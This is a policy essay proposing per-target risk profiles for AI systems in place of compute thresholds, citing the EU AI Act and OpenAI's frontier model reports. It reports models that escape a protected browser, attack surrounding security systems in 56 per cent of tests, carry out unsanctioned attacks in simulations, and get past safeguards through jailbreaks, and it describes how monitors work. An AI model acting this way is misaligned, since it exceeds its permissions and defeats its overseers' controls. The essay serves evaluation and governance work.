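The European Union's AI Act starts from a single quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

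A limit on the amount of computing is easy to check, but it goes out of date. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes it as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with tests of capability. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Even an up-to-date limit would apply equally to a model used in a chat window and the same model used in a payments department.

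OpenAI sets thresholds by field instead. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

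A field threshold comes closer to a profile because it roughly specifies an issue and sometimes a kind of target. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level partly because it broke out of a well-protected browser and, in another test, started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of an operating system. An electricity company would still need to know whether either attack could reach its control room, which depends on how the company has connected its machines.

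A third kind of rule depends on who is using the model. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes this as an attempt to help companies prevent attacks without also helping attackers. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

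Such a rule controls who directs the system but does not name the organisations the system could affect. A trusted tester could use the same functions on his own network or a competitor's. If the tester's contract listed the permitted networks and actions, the evaluator could test whether the controls kept M near zero everywhere else.

### Deciding on release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of access: research in closed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can advance, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A profile would let reviewers decide separately on each stage. In a hypothetical profile, the issue could be whether an attacker takes over a company's network within a week.

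| Version of the model | M over a small firm with no security staff | M over a bank with a full-time security team |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Version for vetted defenders | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Version with all cyber functions | 0.90 | 0.15 |

If the reviewers require an M of at most 0.05 for general release, only the public version passes. If they had tested only against the bank, they would also have passed the version for vetted defenders and exposed thousands of small firms.

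The reviewers need results for the whole system with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 0.59. OpenAI has other safeguards that might stop the user before the tenth attempt, so the refusal rate alone does not determine M. A successful jailbreak only gets an answer from the model, and an attack that uses the answer could still fail.

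### Setting one customer's permissions

A company that has bought an agent can use a profile to decide what to let it do. These invented entries give the accounts agent's M on two issues under three sets of permissions.

| What the agent may do | A supplier goes unpaid over the weekend | The company pays a false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on invoices | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Withhold payments | 0.97 | 0.10 |
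| Withhold and release payments | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The agent's permission to withhold payments creates the first danger, and its permission to release them creates most of the second. The finance director could let the agent withhold suspicious payments, allow only staff to release them, and pay a clerk to be on call at weekends. If the clerk can overrule the agent within an hour, the 0.97 might fall to 0.10 without any change to the model.

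The developer could not have filled in this table alone, because it doesn't know who works at the company on Saturdays. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a general-purpose model to a jet engine that can go into many aircraft. The developer could therefore publish entries for a few standard set-ups, and the customer could repeat the tests where its own set-up differs. There is little official guidance on this so far. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) identified only one formal framework specifically for AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026.

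### Testing for a public body

Public bodies have to treat people equally and justify what they spend, so they need tests that cover both fairness and cost. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 77.6 per cent of the papers they reviewed on agent tests reported neither. About a fifth reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Their review found eight tests of connected public-sector tasks, in areas such as courts, logistics and climate finance.

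A profile can record fairness by listing each group as a separate target. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to check claims, and the agent's M over whether a valid claim fails is 0.02 for people who write in the country's main language and 0.12 for everyone else. If one claimant in ten is in the second group, the average is 0.03. An office that saw only the average might accept the agent, although it is six times as likely to harm people in the second group.

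The counts in the review are approximate because a language model sorted the papers. On a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels agreed poorly with theirs about whether a test covered a whole process, and it classified more tests as doing so. This makes it less likely that the review missed a suitable test. But the model also classified fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than people did, so the review may still have missed one. The general conclusion seems safe because so few papers reported fairness at all.

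Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat a missing criterion as a limit on what a test can show, not as reassurance. The benefits office could follow this advice by marking its untested groups "unknown" and continuing to have a person check their claims.

### Warning exposed organisations

Developers sometimes learn about a danger before the people it threatens do. During one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to vetted partners partly to give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq. Developers could use a profile to extend these warnings to organisations that would not otherwise know they were exposed, such as small clinics that use the affected software.

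The main objection is that a published profile may also guide attackers. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same vulnerable booking system. After a private warning, 600 fix it within a month. After a public warning, which reaches more clinics, 800 fix it. An unfixed clinic has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked that month if attackers don't know about the flaw, and a 10 per cent chance if they do.

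| Situation | Expected attacks after a private warning | Expected attacks after a public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers do not yet know about the flaw | 400 × 0.02 = 8 | 200 × 0.10 = 20 |
| Attackers already know | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 200 × 0.10 = 20 |

The private warning is better if the flaw is still secret; otherwise, the public one is. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the flaw is secret could start with a private warning and a fixed date for publication, then publish early if attacks begin. Before publishing the full warning, she could release the kind of target and a range for M but withhold the means. Some risk would remain, because an attacker would know where to look from the words "small clinics" alone.

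Entries about persuasion or permissions are less of a problem. The supplier that depends on the accounts agent can make other plans once it knows the 0.97 figure, and a stranger who learns the figure gains little without access to the agent.

### Checking whether entries have changed

Each entry should list its test date, its expiry date and the changes that would cancel it, such as a model update, a new tool or a change in the target's defences. If the company's weekend clerk resigns, for example, the entry that relied on her should no longer count.

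Small repeat tests can miss a change. An evaluator would need about 93 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in an agent's success rate from 0.30 to 0.50. Records from ordinary use can help her choose which entries to retest. OpenAI, for example, uses automatic monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. If the monitors began stopping many more tasks that involved payments, she could repeat the payment tests first. A fall in the number of stopped tasks would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be behaving better or the monitors might be missing more.

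The columns of a profile can also change in different directions. OpenAI gave agents difficult tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none, even though Astra was better at cyberattacks. On this evidence, the amount of power rose from Sol to Astra while the propensity to misuse it fell.

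In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, because a model can follow a restriction in one kind of task and violate it in another. They therefore belong in separate entries.

### Nine thousand runs

The number of test runs grows quickly. A profile with 20 targets, 15 issues and 3 levels of access has 20 × 15 × 3 = 900 entries, and ten runs for each make 9,000. The baselines need runs too. If a baseline describes what happens without the system, it can serve all three levels of access, so the profile needs 300 baselines. Ten runs of each bring the total to 12,000.

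GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated network Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, the 9,000 runs would cost about $1.5 million. A large developer could afford that, and most runs would be cheaper. But some entries need people rather than simulations, and the invented test of hospital purchasing managers used 400 of them for a single entry. Public evaluators also have few staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so each would have to set up and check 250 runs for one system.

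Even then, ten runs per entry would leave much uncertain. If an agent fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. There would also be false positives. If the system had no effect on any of the 900 entries, about 45 would seem to show one by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The evaluator can save many runs by testing the highest level of access first. If a system with every tool available has almost no power over a target on some issue, it will usually have no more with fewer tools. There are 300 entries at the highest level. If 60 of them are worrying, she tests those 60 at the two lower levels, for a total of 420 entries instead of 900. She should still test a few of the entries she skipped, because people may trust a system more when it has fewer permissions.

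She can then rank the remaining tests by how much they are likely to improve a decision:

priority = (chance that the result changes the decision × loss avoided if it does) / cost of the test

| Invented entry | Chance of changing the decision | Loss avoided | Cost of the test | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a small firm's network | 0.20 | $5,000,000 | $20,000 | 50 |
| A hospital manager's choice of gloves | 0.30 | $100,000 | $6,000 | 5 |
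| The accounts agent withholding a payment | 0.01 | $200,000 | $1,000 | 2 |

The accounts agent comes last despite its M of 0.97, because everyone at the company already knows that it can withhold payments. Converting losses to dollars brings back the problem of weights, but here the weights only decide what to test first, so a poor choice delays a result without changing its value. Where a loss has no sensible price, such as a patient's death, the evaluator could group those entries separately and test them first.

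### When developers know the tests

Once a regulator publishes its list of entries, developers may improve only those. If the list includes hospitals but not dental clinics, a developer might train its model to refuse to help with attacks on hospitals only. Hospitals would be safer, but the profile would make the model look less dangerous than it was.

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have already seen the material, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory probably does not explain all of its advantage.

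Regulators could use the same approach by keeping some entries secret. Suppose a regulator publishes 50 of the 900 entries and a developer fixes only those. If 85 of the other 850 are dangerous, a random selection of 20 from those 850 will include at least one dangerous entry about 88 per cent of the time. The test must still be sensitive enough to detect the danger. The regulator would need to choose new entries each time, since the developer will learn which ones it failed.

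### A number first, then a profile

A regulator can't order a profile of every AI system, and companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, so a single number is useful as a trigger for closer review. It should be easy to calculate, hard to dispute and available early. It need not measure power accurately, as long as it picks out most of the systems that deserve a closer look. The profile then informs the regulator's decision.

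EU law already works partly this way. For a model classed as posing systemic risk, the code of practice directs the provider to assess at least four dangers, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider also has to consider the model's propensities and "affordances", which include what its surroundings allow it to do. Such an assessment is much closer to a profile than a count of arithmetic steps is. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models, not to AI systems, so it largely does not cover the position of a particular agent in a company's accounts department.

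The best threshold for requiring a profile depends on how many profiles the regulator can handle. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 models released in a year are dangerous. A low threshold might select 200 models, including 18 dangerous ones, and a high threshold might select 50, including 12. The high threshold requires 150 fewer profiles but misses six more dangerous models. A regulator with a small staff could keep the low threshold but start with a short profile of perhaps ten entries, and order a full profile only if any entry was worrying.

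Any computing threshold will miss some systems. The small model that researchers trained to be persuasive could run on a laptop, and the accounts agent's power comes from a permission it was given. A regulator could therefore add other triggers, such as a serious incident or the ability to move more than a certain sum without human approval.

Regulators could also use a profile to release a system from duties that a training-compute threshold imposed too broadly. A provider that contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk has to show that its model poses no such risk despite the computing used to train it. Low entries for power over hospitals, banks and voters would be relevant evidence. The Commission should check who chose the entries, because a provider could easily find 50 targets over which its model has no power.
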